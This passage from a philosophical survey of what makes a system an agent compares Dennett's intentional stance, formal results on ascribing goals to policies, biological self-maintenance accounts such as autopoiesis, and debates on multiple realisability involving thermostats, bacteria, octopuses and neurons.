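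If π is optimal for ε, the theorist may treat the system as if it believed it was in ε and wanted to see ⊤. McGregor and colleagues call ε a teleo-environment because it combines a goal with beliefs about how the world works. These beliefs can be wildly false, since ε need not resemble the system's actual surroundings.

Some interpretation always exists, because in an environment that never returns ⊤, every policy has a success probability of 0 and is therefore optimal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, describe a similar case in which a mouse searches a maze that contains no cheese. Wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other, so the mouse's behaviour is not evidence that it wants cheese.

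One might therefore ask for an environment in which the system's policy is the only optimal one, so that the ascribed goal and beliefs fix exactly what the system does. In their companion paper *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), McGregor and colleagues prove that such an environment exists if and only if the policy is deterministic.

Suppose first that the policy is random. It is then a mixture of two other policies, π₁ and π₂, with weights α and 1 − α, and

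V(π, ε) = αV(π₁, ε) + (1 − α)V(π₂, ε).

An average can't be greater than both of the numbers that go into it, so at least one of π₁ and π₂ does as well as π, and π isn't the only optimal policy.

Suppose that π is deterministic. The theorist can construct a testing environment that returns random sensor values and gives a 3/4 chance of success at each step, as long as the system has always acted as π would. After a single deviation, the system can never succeed again. A system that follows π fails n times in a row with probability (1/4)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so it is certain to succeed eventually. A system that deviates at the first step with probability q never succeeds with probability at least q/4. Any later deviation also leaves some chance of never succeeding, because the random sensor values can produce every situation.

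This result is a problem for attempts to recognise agents by their behaviour. A rock or a thermostat with a welded contact always does the same thing, so it is uniquely optimal for some goal. McGregor and colleagues point out that the theorem challenges tests such as the Bayesian one that Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed in 2018 for telling agents from other devices.

The theorem is less damaging to Dennett, because he requires the interpretation to be economical. Writing down the testing environment requires first writing down the whole policy, so the interpretation is no shorter than the policy itself. Ascribing to a rock the belief that it must do exactly what rocks do takes slightly more bits than the bit map, which is a full record of the rock's behaviour. But the mathematics has no measure of economy. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that they can say which ascriptions are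 consistent with a system's behaviour but not which are better, and they call this a crucial missing part of the work.

They suspect that the limits of real agents provide the answer. In one of their examples, a driver wants to leave the motorway at the second of many identical exits, but has no memory and can't tell which exit this is. If the driver continues with probability p at every exit, the chance of success is p(1 − p), which is greatest at p = 1/2. So among drivers without memory, the only optimal policy is a random one. Restricting what the system can do thus changes which behaviour a goal can single out.

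A more encouraging result for Dennett is that the ascribed beliefs can change over time as a rational agent's would. If a policy is optimal for ε, then after the system acts and receives a sensor value, the rest of its policy is optimal for an updated version of ε. The update follows Bayes's rule but, oddly, also assumes that the system has not yet succeeded. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of succeeding at once and entering environment X, and otherwise enters Y without having succeeded. It can't tell X from Y, and the two call for different actions. It should act as if it were in Y, because in X it has already achieved its goal. The theorist may therefore ascribe to it the belief that it is in Y, even though X is nine times as likely. The ascribed beliefs can fail to update consistently when the system has limited memory, as the driver does.

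### Frames of reference

Dennett's observers choose which stance to take toward a system. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether a system meets each condition for being an agent also depends on choices. Building on the definition by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, they require four properties: individuality, being the source of one's actions, normativity (having goals or norms) and adaptivity. A reference frame is a set of four choices that together determine whether a system has these properties.

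Individuality requires a boundary between the system and its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a stick, which can count as part of a person who is using it to feel their way. An observer can place a learning program's random number generator inside or outside the boundary, and this choice can change, for example, the program's optimal policy.

To be the source of its actions, a system must do more than react to a push. A bird is the source of its wingbeats, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. Abel and colleagues cite a method for finding agents in a causal model. Its result depends on which variables the modeller includes, so it can find an agent with one choice of variables and none with another that is equally plausible.

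The condition of normativity requires a way to separate meaningful goals from empty ones. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° behaves as if that were its goal, and a rock behaves as if its goal were to convince everyone that it is a rock. A goal that gives every outcome a value of zero fits any behaviour. Even when a system clearly has some goal, its behaviour may not show which one. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse that heads for a piece of cheese wants that piece, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

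Whether a system adapts depends on which changes in its behaviour count. A thermostat's output changes with the temperature, so it adapts if any change in output is enough. But it always gives the same output for the same input, so an observer can also see it as following one fixed rule without adapting. This may explain why Franklin and Graesser accepted the thermostat as an agent while others objected that it merely reacts.

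These examples show that people can agree on all the physical facts about a thermostat and disagree about whether it is an agent, but they don't support Abel and colleagues' claim that the choice between frames is arbitrary. In physics, an object's speed also depends on a frame of reference, but its speed relative to a given frame is objective, and there are exact rules for converting between frames. Abel and colleagues have no such rules yet. They say they offer no formal proof and that it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, though they suggest predictive power could be one.

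Dependence on a frame also doesn't favour Dennett over the computationalist. Chalmers says that there can be many mappings and that what holds under each is still an objective fact. A computationalist could say the same about frames.

### Whether interpretation needs an interpreter

If agency depends on interpretation, it seems to require an interpreter. But interpreters have beliefs and want to predict things, so they are agents too. If they are agents only because someone else interprets them as agents, that person also needs an interpreter, and so on without end. If they are agents in their own right, some agency doesn't depend on interpretation.

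Dennett's definition of a real pattern provides a reply to the regress objection. It requires that an efficient description exist, whether or not anyone has thought of it. The last person on Earth would still be predictable from the intentional stance, just as a sugar lump is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water. No actual interpreter is necessary, so the regress doesn't start.

The reply still gives observers a role. Dennett writes that a pattern is by definition something an observer could recognise, and he calls this link "loose but unbreakable". McAllister, in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, similarly describes a pattern as an objective feature of data that becomes significant only when an observer picks it out. When two patterns fit equally well, as in Ella's case, Dennett leaves the choice to the observer. So the reply supports the claim that Ella is an agent better than it supports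 the claim that she has one particular set of beliefs, because if nobody interpreted her, both patterns would exist and neither would be the correct one.

Dennett also argues in *True Believers* that beings who observe, theorise and communicate can't avoid seeing themselves as intentional systems. The Martians could do without the intentional stance towards humans but not towards themselves. This explains why every interpreter will count themselves as an agent, but it doesn't stop the regress, because a description can be unavoidable and still be false. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* goes further and suggests that people's own beliefs and desires result from parts of their minds taking the intentional stance towards other parts. This raises the regress again, because one can ask whether those parts are agents.

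### Same behaviour, different inner workings

Dennett and the computationalists will usually agree about which systems are agents, because a system that behaves like an agent normally does so through the program it runs. They disagree about systems that respond identically to every possible series of inputs but work differently inside. The heater controller's table, for example, has two states, IDLE and HEAT, but its output depends only on the current input. A device with a single state and two rules, COLD gives ON and WARM gives OFF, would behave identically but would not implement the two-state automaton, because nothing in it would record the last reading. To a computationalist, the two devices run different computations, and it is possible that only one of them is the right kind to be an agent. An interpretation based on behaviour alone can't distinguish them. McGregor and colleagues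 make the same point more generally, noting that many different machines give rise to a single transducer.

This question matters little for a heater, but it also arises when we compare a person with a giant table listing that person's response to every possible history of inputs. Chalmers's replacement argument doesn't cover this case. By Dennett's test, the table has the same beliefs and goals as the person. Nobody could build such a table, because even with only two possible inputs at each step, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, histories of a hundred steps. The example therefore tests the two views' definitions of agency, not their predictions about real machines.

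The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs are real only if the pattern in people's behaviour matches a pattern of structures in their brains. Dennett replied that a clear pattern can come from a process that contains nothing like it. He made one set of striped pictures by printing clean bars and adding noise, and another by scattering dots around five centres and repeatedly sharpening the contrast until edges appeared. Someone looking closely can tell them apart, but it can still be reasonable to describe both as bars. In his view, beliefs might likewise come from many small processes in the brain, none of which corresponds to any particular belief. He takes a similar view of computation. If two people predict a machine's behaviour equally well but describe it as two different Turing machines, he thinks there is no answer to which one it really is.

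Inner workings do matter to Dennett as causes of behaviour, and behaviour often reveals them. McGregor and colleagues note that a theory of beliefs may need to include information processing to explain an agent's delays and errors. For example, someone who multiplies two long numbers in their head takes longer and makes different mistakes from someone who remembers the answer. If behaviour includes such details, few systems that differ inside will behave exactly alike. But Dennett treats the delays and errors as more behaviour to predict, while a computationalist treats them as evidence of which program is running and holds that the program makes the system an agent.

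## The view that agents are self-maintaining organisms and not computations

Many theoretical biologists hold that agency starts with systems that keep themselves in existence, as do philosophers in the enactive tradition, which explains minds by the activity of living bodies. In their view, organisms are the clearest examples of such systems and perhaps the only ones so far. A bacterium, for instance, has to find food or it falls apart. They deny that a thermostat is an agent because it makes no difference to the thermostat whether the room is warm, so it has no goals of its own. Computationalists and Dennett can both accept a thermostat as a very simple agent.

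### Systems that produce themselves

In the 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called such systems autopoietic, from the Greek for "self-making". An autopoietic system is a network of processes that continually produces the parts on which those processes depend. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) describes how this works in a cell. Metabolism makes the cell's proteins, nucleic acids and fats. The proteins fold into working shapes only if the fluid inside the cell has the right composition. The cell controls that composition by moving substances across its membrane, which consists of fats and proteins that metabolism made.

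Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, reduces the idea to a protocell, a simple precursor of a living cell, with three reactions:

- A → B + W
- B → C + M
- C + F → 2A

F is food from outside, W is waste, and M is a molecule that joins others of its kind to form a membrane. One round of the cycle uses one F, turns one A into two, and adds one M to the membrane. The membrane keeps the chemicals from drifting apart, and the reactions keep the membrane from decaying. Things can therefore go well or badly for the protocell. If B produces M too slowly, the membrane disintegrates. If the membrane lets food in too fast, the protocell bursts, and if too slowly, the cycle runs down.

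A rock also persists, but without having to do anything. A tornado is more like an organism, because it lasts only while energy flows through it, and its own pattern helps keep the air moving. But it can't do anything to keep itself going when the weather changes.

The bacterium *E. coli* swims in a straight line for a while, then tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. When the concentration of sugar has been rising, the bacterium tumbles less often, so on average it moves towards the sugar. It has information only about whether the concentration is rising or falling, not about where it is. It then uses the sugar as energy and material to rebuild itself, including the filaments it swims with.

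### The 2009 definition

Barandiaran and colleagues found a common core in earlier definitions of agency and turned it into three conditions in their own definition. They consider each condition necessary and the three together sufficient.

The first condition is individuality. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings, as a cell does by making and repairing its membrane. A desk, a lamp and a computer, by contrast, form one "workplace" only because somebody uses them together. If every system needed an observer to separate it from its surroundings, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end.

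The second condition, which they call interactional asymmetry, is that the system is the source of its activity. This can't simply mean that the system supplies the energy, since a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind. Nor can it mean that the system has more influence than its surroundings on what happens. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in almost the same way, apart from a split second at the start. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look for control over the conditions of the interaction:

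- dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
- dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
- Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the system, E is the state of its environment, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how the two affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical. In the third, the system changes some of the conditions in Q, labeled p, during a period T. The diver's muscles carry her over the edge, which replaces support from the ground with free fall. The environment doesn't usually change the conditions of the interaction in this way.

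The third condition is normativity, which means the system acts according to its own goals or norms. Parkinson's tremors come from the person's own body, but they are not actions because they serve no norm. A system can fail to meet a norm, as when a bacterium fails to find food, but it can't disobey a law of nature such as gravity. The second condition is still needed, because when a cat warms her kitten, the warmth serves the kitten's needs but the mother is the one acting. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions.

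Barandiaran and colleagues then describe a kind of organisation that would produce all three. An agent is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down in isolation. The network must also adjust its interaction with its environment in ways that help maintain some of these processes.

This definition relies less on an observer than Dennett's does, but the observer still has choices to make. Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledge that a modeller often decides whether something counts as a condition of the interaction or as another variable. They also leave open whether an agent includes the parts of its surroundings that it regularly remakes. A beaver and its dam depend on each other, so the definition seems to make the dam part of the beaver. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (Ohmura, Carr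 and Kuniyoshi, 2026) notes that McGregor criticised the definition in 2016 as hard to express mathematically and proposed interpreting systems from the outside instead. His later work on the intentional stance follows that proposal.

### Where goals come from

Nothing in a thermostat determines whether its goal is to warm a room or to refill a tank. A bacterium's need for sugar is different, because it would stop existing without food. The biological view therefore offers an account of what a system's goals are about, which the heater controller's table leaves open.

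Biologists disagree about what gives an organism its goals. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that goals come from the organism's present organisation and what it needs to continue. Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, emphasise its evolutionary history. On their view, food means something good to bacteria today because ancestors that swam towards it survived and reproduced more than others.

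The two accounts can classify the same behavior differently. *Agency at the Interface* (Horibe and Suzuki, 2025) describes how *E. coli* switches off genes for respiration when the temperature rises, because in its usual environment warmth comes before a loss of oxygen. If an experimenter supplies oxygen whenever it gets warm, this response no longer helps the bacterium. On the historical account, it is then a mistake about what warmth means. The 2009 definition has more trouble accounting for the response, because it counts an adjustment as adaptive only if the adjustment helps maintain the system. But the historical account has trouble with a perfect copy of a bacterium that chemists assemble from scratch. The copy would have no ancestors and therefore, on this account, no goals, even though it would starve without sugar.

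A third account starts from behaviour. A cheetah chasing a gazelle turns whichever way the gazelle jumps. The goal of catching prey explains these turns, and it would explain similar movements by an amoeba hunting smaller cells, although the mechanisms are completely different. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, argues that self-maintenance shows how agency fits into the physical world but doesn't explain why an agent does one thing rather than another. Explanations by goals do that, but they don't show what physically makes a system an agent. Fulda wants to combine the two, using behaviour to specify what agency is and self-maintenance to explain how organisms physically achieve it.

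A guided missile also turns when its target turns. Fulda doesn't count it as an agent because its designers gave it its goal, whereas an organism's goals are intrinsic. But a goal's outside origin can't be all that separates the missile from an organism, since natural selection shaped the bacterium's goals and other people shape many of a person's. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that norms can come from society, as long as the individual internalises them and is affected by success or failure. By that standard, the missile lacks goals because hitting the target does nothing to maintain the missile.

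### Jaeger's argument that algorithms only imitate agency

Jaeger argues that no algorithm running on a digital computer can be an agent. People choose its task, its data and its measure of success, so it always acts on somebody else's behalf. He accepts that algorithms outperform people at many tasks, but he thinks agency depends on how a system is organised rather than its size or capability.

Computers keep software separate from hardware, so one machine can run many programs, but according to Jaeger, cells have no such separation. A gene resembles a piece of code, since groups of three DNA letters stand for particular amino acids. But the enzymes that read the genes are also products of the genes, as if a program had to keep manufacturing its own processor. Nor do genes alone determine the final shape of a protein, which also depends on conditions throughout the cell. Unlike a cell, an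 algorithm spends no energy on staying in existence, and anyone can store it, erase it and load it again.

Unlike general-purpose computers, cells have no separate software, but this doesn't show that they run no computations. A mechanical thermostat has no separate software either, and it still satisfies Chalmers's definition of implementation.

Jaeger also argues that most physical processes do not compute anything. Alan Turing's theory describes what people do when they calculate by rote, using symbols that stand for something, and a physical process such as a river's flow contains no symbols. If computation requires meaning, and only living agents can supply meaning, then explaining agents as computations is circular.

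The circularity depends on including meaning in the definition of computation, and Chalmers's definition doesn't include it. Jaeger's argument is therefore more effective against people who define computation by what its symbols represent.

### Causation by the whole organism

If a bacterium is an agent, it should be the bacterium that causes its movements. Potter and Mitchell consider three ways in which this could be false. The bacterium's surroundings might determine what it does, one of its parts might do so, or its smallest constituents might leave nothing for the whole to cause, as in Kim's exclusion argument. They propose eight criteria that they think would jointly rule out all three:

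| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Thermodynamic autonomy | A boundary, and energy use that keeps the system out of equilibrium with its surroundings |
| Persistence | Lasting long enough to have effects |
| Endogenous activity | Activity that starts inside the system |
| Holistic integration | Parts that constantly affect one another |
| Low-level indeterminacy | Microscopic laws that don't fix exactly what happens next |
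| Multiple realisability | Effects that depend on patterns which different microscopic states can produce |
| Historicity | A past that explains why the patterns have these effects |
| Agent-level normativity | Outcomes that are good or bad for the whole system |

The first three concern the system's independence from its surroundings. The human brain, for example, is active even at rest, and a task typically changes activity in the relevant areas by only 1–2%. Holistic integration is supposed to prevent any single part from being the real cause. Biologists know the pathway from a bacterium's receptors to its swimming, but the cell's metabolic state changes how this pathway responds, so the same chemical can lead to different behaviour.

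The remaining criteria concern the lowest level. Many neurons fire if enough signals reach them within a certain time, whatever the exact arrangement of the signals. Their firing therefore depends on the overall pattern, and they respond to it because natural selection or learning set them up to do so. Natural selection favours whole organisms, so Potter and Mitchell conclude that the meaning of the pattern belongs to the organism and not to its neurons.

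The account is physicalist because it adds no soul or vital force. Every state of the organism is realised in its physical parts, and the criteria describe only how those parts are organised and how they came to be that way.

Indeterminacy is the most doubtful of the eight. Quantum mechanics gives only probabilities for what a system will do next, and Potter and Mitchell think this leaves room for higher-level causes. But on some interpretations of quantum mechanics the underlying laws are deterministic, and it would be strange if whether bacteria are agents depended on which interpretation is right. The argument from multiple realisability doesn't need indeterminacy, since a pattern can make a difference in a deterministic system too. Ohmura and colleagues also object to holistic integration, arguing that however closely the parts interact, the whole need not have any causal power beyond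 those interactions.

Potter and Mitchell's argument is also more compatible with computationalism than Jaeger's. They describe an organism as a pattern that persists while its atoms are replaced, and they say that systems other than organisms could meet their criteria.

### Organisms and machines on one scale

Potter and Mitchell treat each criterion as a matter of degree, and several recent papers use similar scales to compare organisms with artificial systems. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, distinguish tools, "agentic" systems that appear to have agency, and "agential" systems that produce and maintain themselves. They place programs built on large language models in the middle group and only organisms in the last. Ohmura and colleagues propose four levels: pursuing a goal, switching between goals,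 generating goals, and determining one's own actions. They note that researchers disagree about which level should be called "agency".

Horibe and Suzuki give the most detailed comparison. They first ask whether a system condenses its many microscopic states into a few larger-scale variables, and then whether those variables constrain its parts. In a bacterium, for instance, the level of one signalling molecule summarizes information from outside the cell and controls the filaments it swims with. Finally, they ask whether the system has generated its own way of working, so that no observer's fixed model fully matches how it works.

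| System | Condenses its states | Condensed states constrain its parts | Self-generated gap | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling stone | No | Not applicable | Not applicable | No |
| Governor of a steam engine | No | Yes | Not applicable | No |
| Cart with light sensors wired to its motors | No | No | Not applicable | No |
| Deep learning system | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Minimal |
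| Human | Yes | Yes | Yes | Maximal |

Only the last test separates deep learning systems from bacteria. Horibe and Suzuki say that deep learning systems fail it because training adjusts them to fit goals or data from outside, while a bacterium reorganises itself to stay alive. Some of their evidence doesn't support this contrast. When experimenters reversed the usual relation between warmth and oxygen, *E. coli* lost its old response through evolution. Fruit flies that lived in darkness for 1,400 generations lost working genes for light receptors. These changes happened across a lineage, not within one organism, and they resemble engineers retraining a network on new data. The test also depends on how a system came about, so of two systems that now work the same way, one could pass and the other fail.

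### Whether a program could maintain itself

If organisms are patterns that outlast their matter, a computationalist can ask why a program couldn't have the same pattern. The circular organisation of the protocell is not an obstacle. Let A, B, C and F stand for the amounts of each chemical, and k₁, k₂ and k₃ for the rate constants of the three reactions. Ordinary chemistry then gives

- dA/dt = 2k₃CF − k₁A
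- dB/dt = k₁A − k₂B
- dC/dt = k₂B − k₃CF

Each amount depends on the others, but a computer can use the present amounts to calculate what they will be a moment later. Jaeger agrees that programs can reproduce self-producing dynamics. John von Neumann designed patterns that copy themselves on a grid of cells, and later researchers wrote programs that rewrite their own rules.

Jaeger nevertheless thinks that every such simulation leaves something out. He relies on an argument by the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen that no algorithm can fully capture an organism whose parts define one another in a circle. Rosen based this argument on category theory, a branch of mathematics about relations between structures. Even if he was right, what the simulation misses may not matter for agency. Jaeger says that a simulation can't capture everything an organism might do or evolve into, but the 2009 definition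 doesn't require an agent to have unlimited potential, so a bacterium that could only ever follow sugar would still qualify.

The computationalist has more difficulty explaining what a simulated protocell maintains. When its membrane breaks, some numbers in the computer's memory change, but the memory chips are unharmed. In this respect self-maintenance is like digestion, which Chalmers agrees a computer can't perform just by running the right program.

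The computationalist could reply that the simulated protocell maintains itself in its simulated surroundings. This reply assumes that a pattern in memory can be an individual with something to lose, even if the machine that runs it is in no danger. Engineers could also put the program in a robot that repairs its own body and replaces its own chips. But the program alone would not make the robot an agent, because another robot could run the same program while relying on engineers for repairs.

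### Whether the conditions describe life or agency

Suppose two robots behave identically, except that one repairs itself at night and engineers repair the other. It seems arbitrary to say that only the first has goals during the day. Similarly, a patient whose heart and lungs depend on machines can still decide whom to see and what to read. A defender of the biological view can answer that the patient's brain still sustains its own activity, but then agency no longer depends on keeping one's whole body alive.

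People also act against their own survival. Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice in nature by its benefits for relatives, and he treats human suicide as a peculiar exception that takes great effort. A hunger strike is harder to treat as an exception. The striker has a clear goal, plans for it and resists strong urges to eat, so the strike is a better example of agency than most eating is.

Barandiaran and colleagues can account for the hunger striker because they regard life as sufficient for agency but not necessary. Habits, patterns of brain activity and social practices can also form networks whose parts sustain one another, and these networks can have their own norms. A hunger striker may be maintaining a political commitment even though this harms their body. This broader definition does not require cells or metabolism, and Barandiaran and colleagues suggest using robots to study self-sustaining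 habits.

The broader version is much closer to computationalism, since both views define agents by their organisation. But Barandiaran and colleagues still require processes that would run down without one another, as a habit fades without practice, whereas a computationalist can accept an agent whose program would stay intact on a disk for years without running.

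## Whether the same agent could be made of different materials

Computationalists expect neurons, microchips and perhaps other materials to be able to run the same program, and so to make the same kind of agent. This idea, called multiple realisability, follows from their view and is also one of the main reasons for holding it. Putnam relied on it when he used hungry octopuses to argue that mental states are not brain states. Polger and Shapiro (2023) suggest in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization* that most philosophers find the idea obvious because they think of minds as computational and know that one word processor can run on many machines. If so, multiple realisability supports computationalism less than it seems to, since people who believe it only because they are already computationalists cannot use it as evidence for their view.

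### Jade and the laws of agency

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, grants that creatures with very different bodies can all be in pain, and argues that this makes pain unfit to be a scientific kind. He compares it to jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. If geologists examined millions of pieces of jade, found them all green, and then discovered that every piece was jadeite, they would have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none about nephrite. "Jade is green" is two laws joined together, and evidence for one doesn't carry over to the other.

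Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, illustrates the reasoning with medicine. Suppose that ibuprofen has helped 50,000 people with arthritis, each of whom therefore has "arthritis or lupus". If these cases confirmed that ibuprofen helps everyone with arthritis or lupus, they would also confirm that it helps people with lupus, although nobody tested it on them. The inference fails because the alternatives are physically very different, not because the category contains the word "or". Every emerald is either African or non-African, but emeralds are so alike that green ones from Africa are good evidence about the rest.

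For a functionalist, being in pain means being in some state with the right causes and effects. Suppose that only three states fit this description: N₁ in humans, N₂ in reptiles and N₃ in Martians. Then

pain = N₁ or N₂ or N₃,

and pain is a mixture like jade. Kim considers the possible law that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety. Experiments on humans could confirm it for humans, but it would hold because of how human brains are wired, and Martian brains have different wiring. He adds an argument from causation. Sciences group things by their causal powers, and each instance of pain has exactly the causal powers of the physical state that realises it. Pains with different physical bases therefore belong to different scientific kinds. There could be a science of human pain and another of Martian pain, but no science of pain in general.

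Kim's argument also applies to agents. If an agent is anything with some physical organisation that runs the right kind of program, then a general theory of agents would be a collection of separate theories about brains, microchips and whatever else can run such a program. There could still be agents, and people could apply the word "agent" correctly, just as jewellers can apply the word "jade" correctly even though it names no single mineral.

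The weakest step is the inference from different causal powers to different kinds. McClamrock points out in *Emergence Unscathed* that members of a kind don't have to share all their causal powers. Astronomers group orbiting bodies by mass, position and movement, and ignore what they are made of. A variable in a computer program is an even better example. During a single run, it may move between places in memory, or from memory to a disk, and may be compressed at one moment and not at the next. These physical forms may have nothing in common that distinguishes them from the forms of other variables, but they all play the same part in the program.

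McClamrock's examples show that a kind can be useful to science despite having very different realisers, but they don't show that "agent" is such a kind. Block gives a reason to think some psychological kinds are. His Disney Principle is that the laws of nature limit what can think and talk, so teacups can do so in Disney films but not in the real world. Within those limits, natural selection, learning and deliberate design push different systems towards similar solutions.

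His best example is a discovery by the psychologist Roger Shepard. Someone who likes an unfamiliar fruit will probably try another that looks much the same, and is less likely to try one that looks different. Shepard represented similarity as distance in an abstract space. In all the data he examined, which included pigeons' perception of colours and people's perception of Morse code, the tendency to treat a new stimulus like the old one fell roughly exponentially with the distance d between them:

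g(d) = e^(−kd)

Here k is a constant that determines how fast the tendency falls. If the tendency halves over one unit of distance, it falls to a quarter over two. Shepard also showed that a good engineer would build this curve into a creature, given some simple assumptions about the creature's needs and surroundings. Block would therefore expect to find the curve in other evolved creatures, and even in an all-purpose artificial one.

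Other regularities depend on the material. Some people who have lost a hand feel a touch on the cheek as a touch on the missing hand, because the brain areas that receive signals from the two are next to each other. This gives us little reason to expect the same of a Martian. Block concludes that being a kind is a matter of degree and depends on what one wants to predict. On that view, "agent" could be a good kind for predicting how systems learn and choose, but a poor one for predicting how damage affects them.

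However, Shepard's curve follows so directly from his assumptions that, as Block notes, one could discover it without much experiment. General laws of agency may likewise be closer to theorems than to empirical laws. Polger and Shapiro make a related point about Putnam's example of a square peg one inch wide, which doesn't fit through a round hole one inch across, whatever the peg and the board are made of. They think the explanation is geometrical and reveals no special kind of thing with many realisers. This may disappoint psychologists who want an independent science, but computationalists have less reason to mind, because they already think that theorems about a program apply to every system that runs it.

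### When two systems share a state

Kim accepts that very different creatures share mental states, but other critics doubt it. The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro used corkscrews to show how easy it is to see multiple realisation where there is none. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one differ physically and do the same job, but they do it in the same way. In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Polger and Shapiro proposed four conditions for things of types A and B to realise one kind in different ways:

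1. One science or system of classification puts As and Bs in the same kind.
2. Another puts them in different kinds.
3. The features that lead the second classification to separate them are among those that lead the first to group them together.
4. The difference between them is distinct from the variation that the first classification already recognises within the kind.

The steel and aluminium corkscrews fail the third condition, because their particular metals play no part in how they remove corks. A tool that grips the sides of the cork with two prongs would meet it, since it uses the prongs to remove corks. The fourth condition excludes cases where a physical difference merely accounts for a psychological one. For example, if two people have slightly different eye pigments and therefore match colours slightly differently, they don't have the same colour vision in two forms.

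Putnam himself used the octopus as an example, noting that its camera-like eyes are built much like ours but evolved from different kinds of cells. Polger calls this misleading in his review of *Other Minds*, a book about octopuses by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, because the common ancestor of octopuses and humans already had light-sensitive cells. The eyes may therefore be too similar to meet the second condition. The nervous systems are a better candidate because they are organised very differently, and this organisation is part of how each animal sees.

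But the more the nervous systems differ, the less certain the first condition becomes. Octopuses learn from reward and punishment, play with objects that aren't food and have something like sleep. They also have very different bodies and surroundings from ours, and Godfrey-Smith suggests that the usual division between brain and body doesn't apply to them. If their nervous systems differ from ours because they perceive and feel differently, the fourth condition fails too. Polger concludes that octopuses are "kind-of-the-same, and kind-of-different", whereas Putnam needed a state that is definitely the same psychologically and definitely different physically.

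Birds are a problem for Putnam's argument for the opposite reason. They hear well without a neocortex, the layered outer part of a mammal's brain, and use ball-like clusters of cells instead. This looks like multiple realisation, but *Bird Brains* (Polger and Shapiro, 2017) cites research by the neuroscientist Harvey Karten and others showing that the neurons involved are of very similar types and have nearly identical connections. Their arrangement in layers or clusters may then matter no more than the metal of a corkscrew. Polger and Shapiro do accept one case of multiple realisation from nature, the compound eyes of insects and the camera eyes of mammals, as Godman notes in a review of *The Multiple Realization Book*.

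These criteria count more against Putnam's claim about hunger than against the claim that octopuses and humans are both agents. An octopus hunting a crab perceives the crab, has a goal and acts to further that goal, even if its hunger is quite unlike a person's. The differences between octopus and human nervous systems also affect how each animal does these things, so agency seems to meet all four criteria. But a critic could reply that it meets them only because "agent" is so broad a term that it was bound to apply to very different systems.

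### The choice of grain

The philosophers William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale turned this reply into a general objection in 1999. *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (Cao, 2022) summarises their argument. Different brains seem to share the same mental states because people describe mental states coarsely, using words like "pain", but compare brains in fine detail. A human brain and an octopus brain would have as much in common as the two animals' pains if people described the brains just as coarsely, and the pains would differ too if people described them in as much detail as the brains.

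Two devices can run the same program at one level of detail, or grain, and different programs at a finer one. Suppose a heater controller works like the two-state one but also records whether the number of cold readings in a row is odd or even. It has two heating states, HEAT-1 and HEAT-2, and alternates between them while the room stays cold. If we treat both as HEAT, the device satisfies the original table. Anything that runs this finer program therefore also runs the coarser one, but an ordinary thermostat runs only the coarser one. The sameness at the coarser grain and the difference at the finer grain are both facts about the devices.

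Computationalists have difficulty choosing the level of detail that matters for agency. In a coarse enough description, a heater and the valve of a water tank are the same agent, and a person isn't very different from either. But if the description is detailed enough, a human brain may be the only thing that can run a human being's program.

Cao argues that the second possibility is more serious than most functionalists assume. Neurons are more complicated than the on-off switches functionalists usually picture, which a chip could easily replace. For example, neurons respond to nitric oxide, a gas that spreads through the surrounding tissue. Astrocytes, which aren't neurons, help regulate the connections between neurons, and in fruit flies they directly control the startle response. The brain also uses largely the same chemistry to stay alive and to process information. ATP, the molecule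 that supplies cells with energy, also acts as a signal in the brain.

This affects the thought experiment in which surgeons replace Chalmers's neurons with chips. Each chip must respond to everything the neuron responds to and change in the same ways, because those changes determine its later responses. A device that did all this might have to be very much like a neuron. In principle a computer could calculate the neuron's behaviour, but simulating the interaction of just two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation. Cao doesn't deny that a system with exactly the same organisation as a brain would have the same mental states, but questions whether the laws of nature allow anything but a brain to have that organisation.

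The philosopher William Lycan objected in 1981 to identifying mental states with anything so specific, because "neuron" can be a functional description just as "pain" can, and a theory that requires neurons excludes other possible minds merely for having different biology. Cao accepts the label of chauvinist, but applies the argument only to the full range of mental states that an animal has in ordinary life. Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about other realisers for narrow abilities under restricted conditions, because far fewer details matter. Artificial neural networks, for instance, already reproduce some species-typical responses to within a plausible margin of error.

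Most agents don't have to duplicate a human being, so agency in general doesn't seem to require matching the finest physical details. The details that matter are those that affect what a system perceives, what it pursues and how it acts. Speed is one of these, because a system that needed an hour to notice a flying brick could never duck in time. But if a robot could find its way home without anything like nitric oxide, nitric oxide isn't necessary for having the goal of getting home, even if it is part of how people do it.

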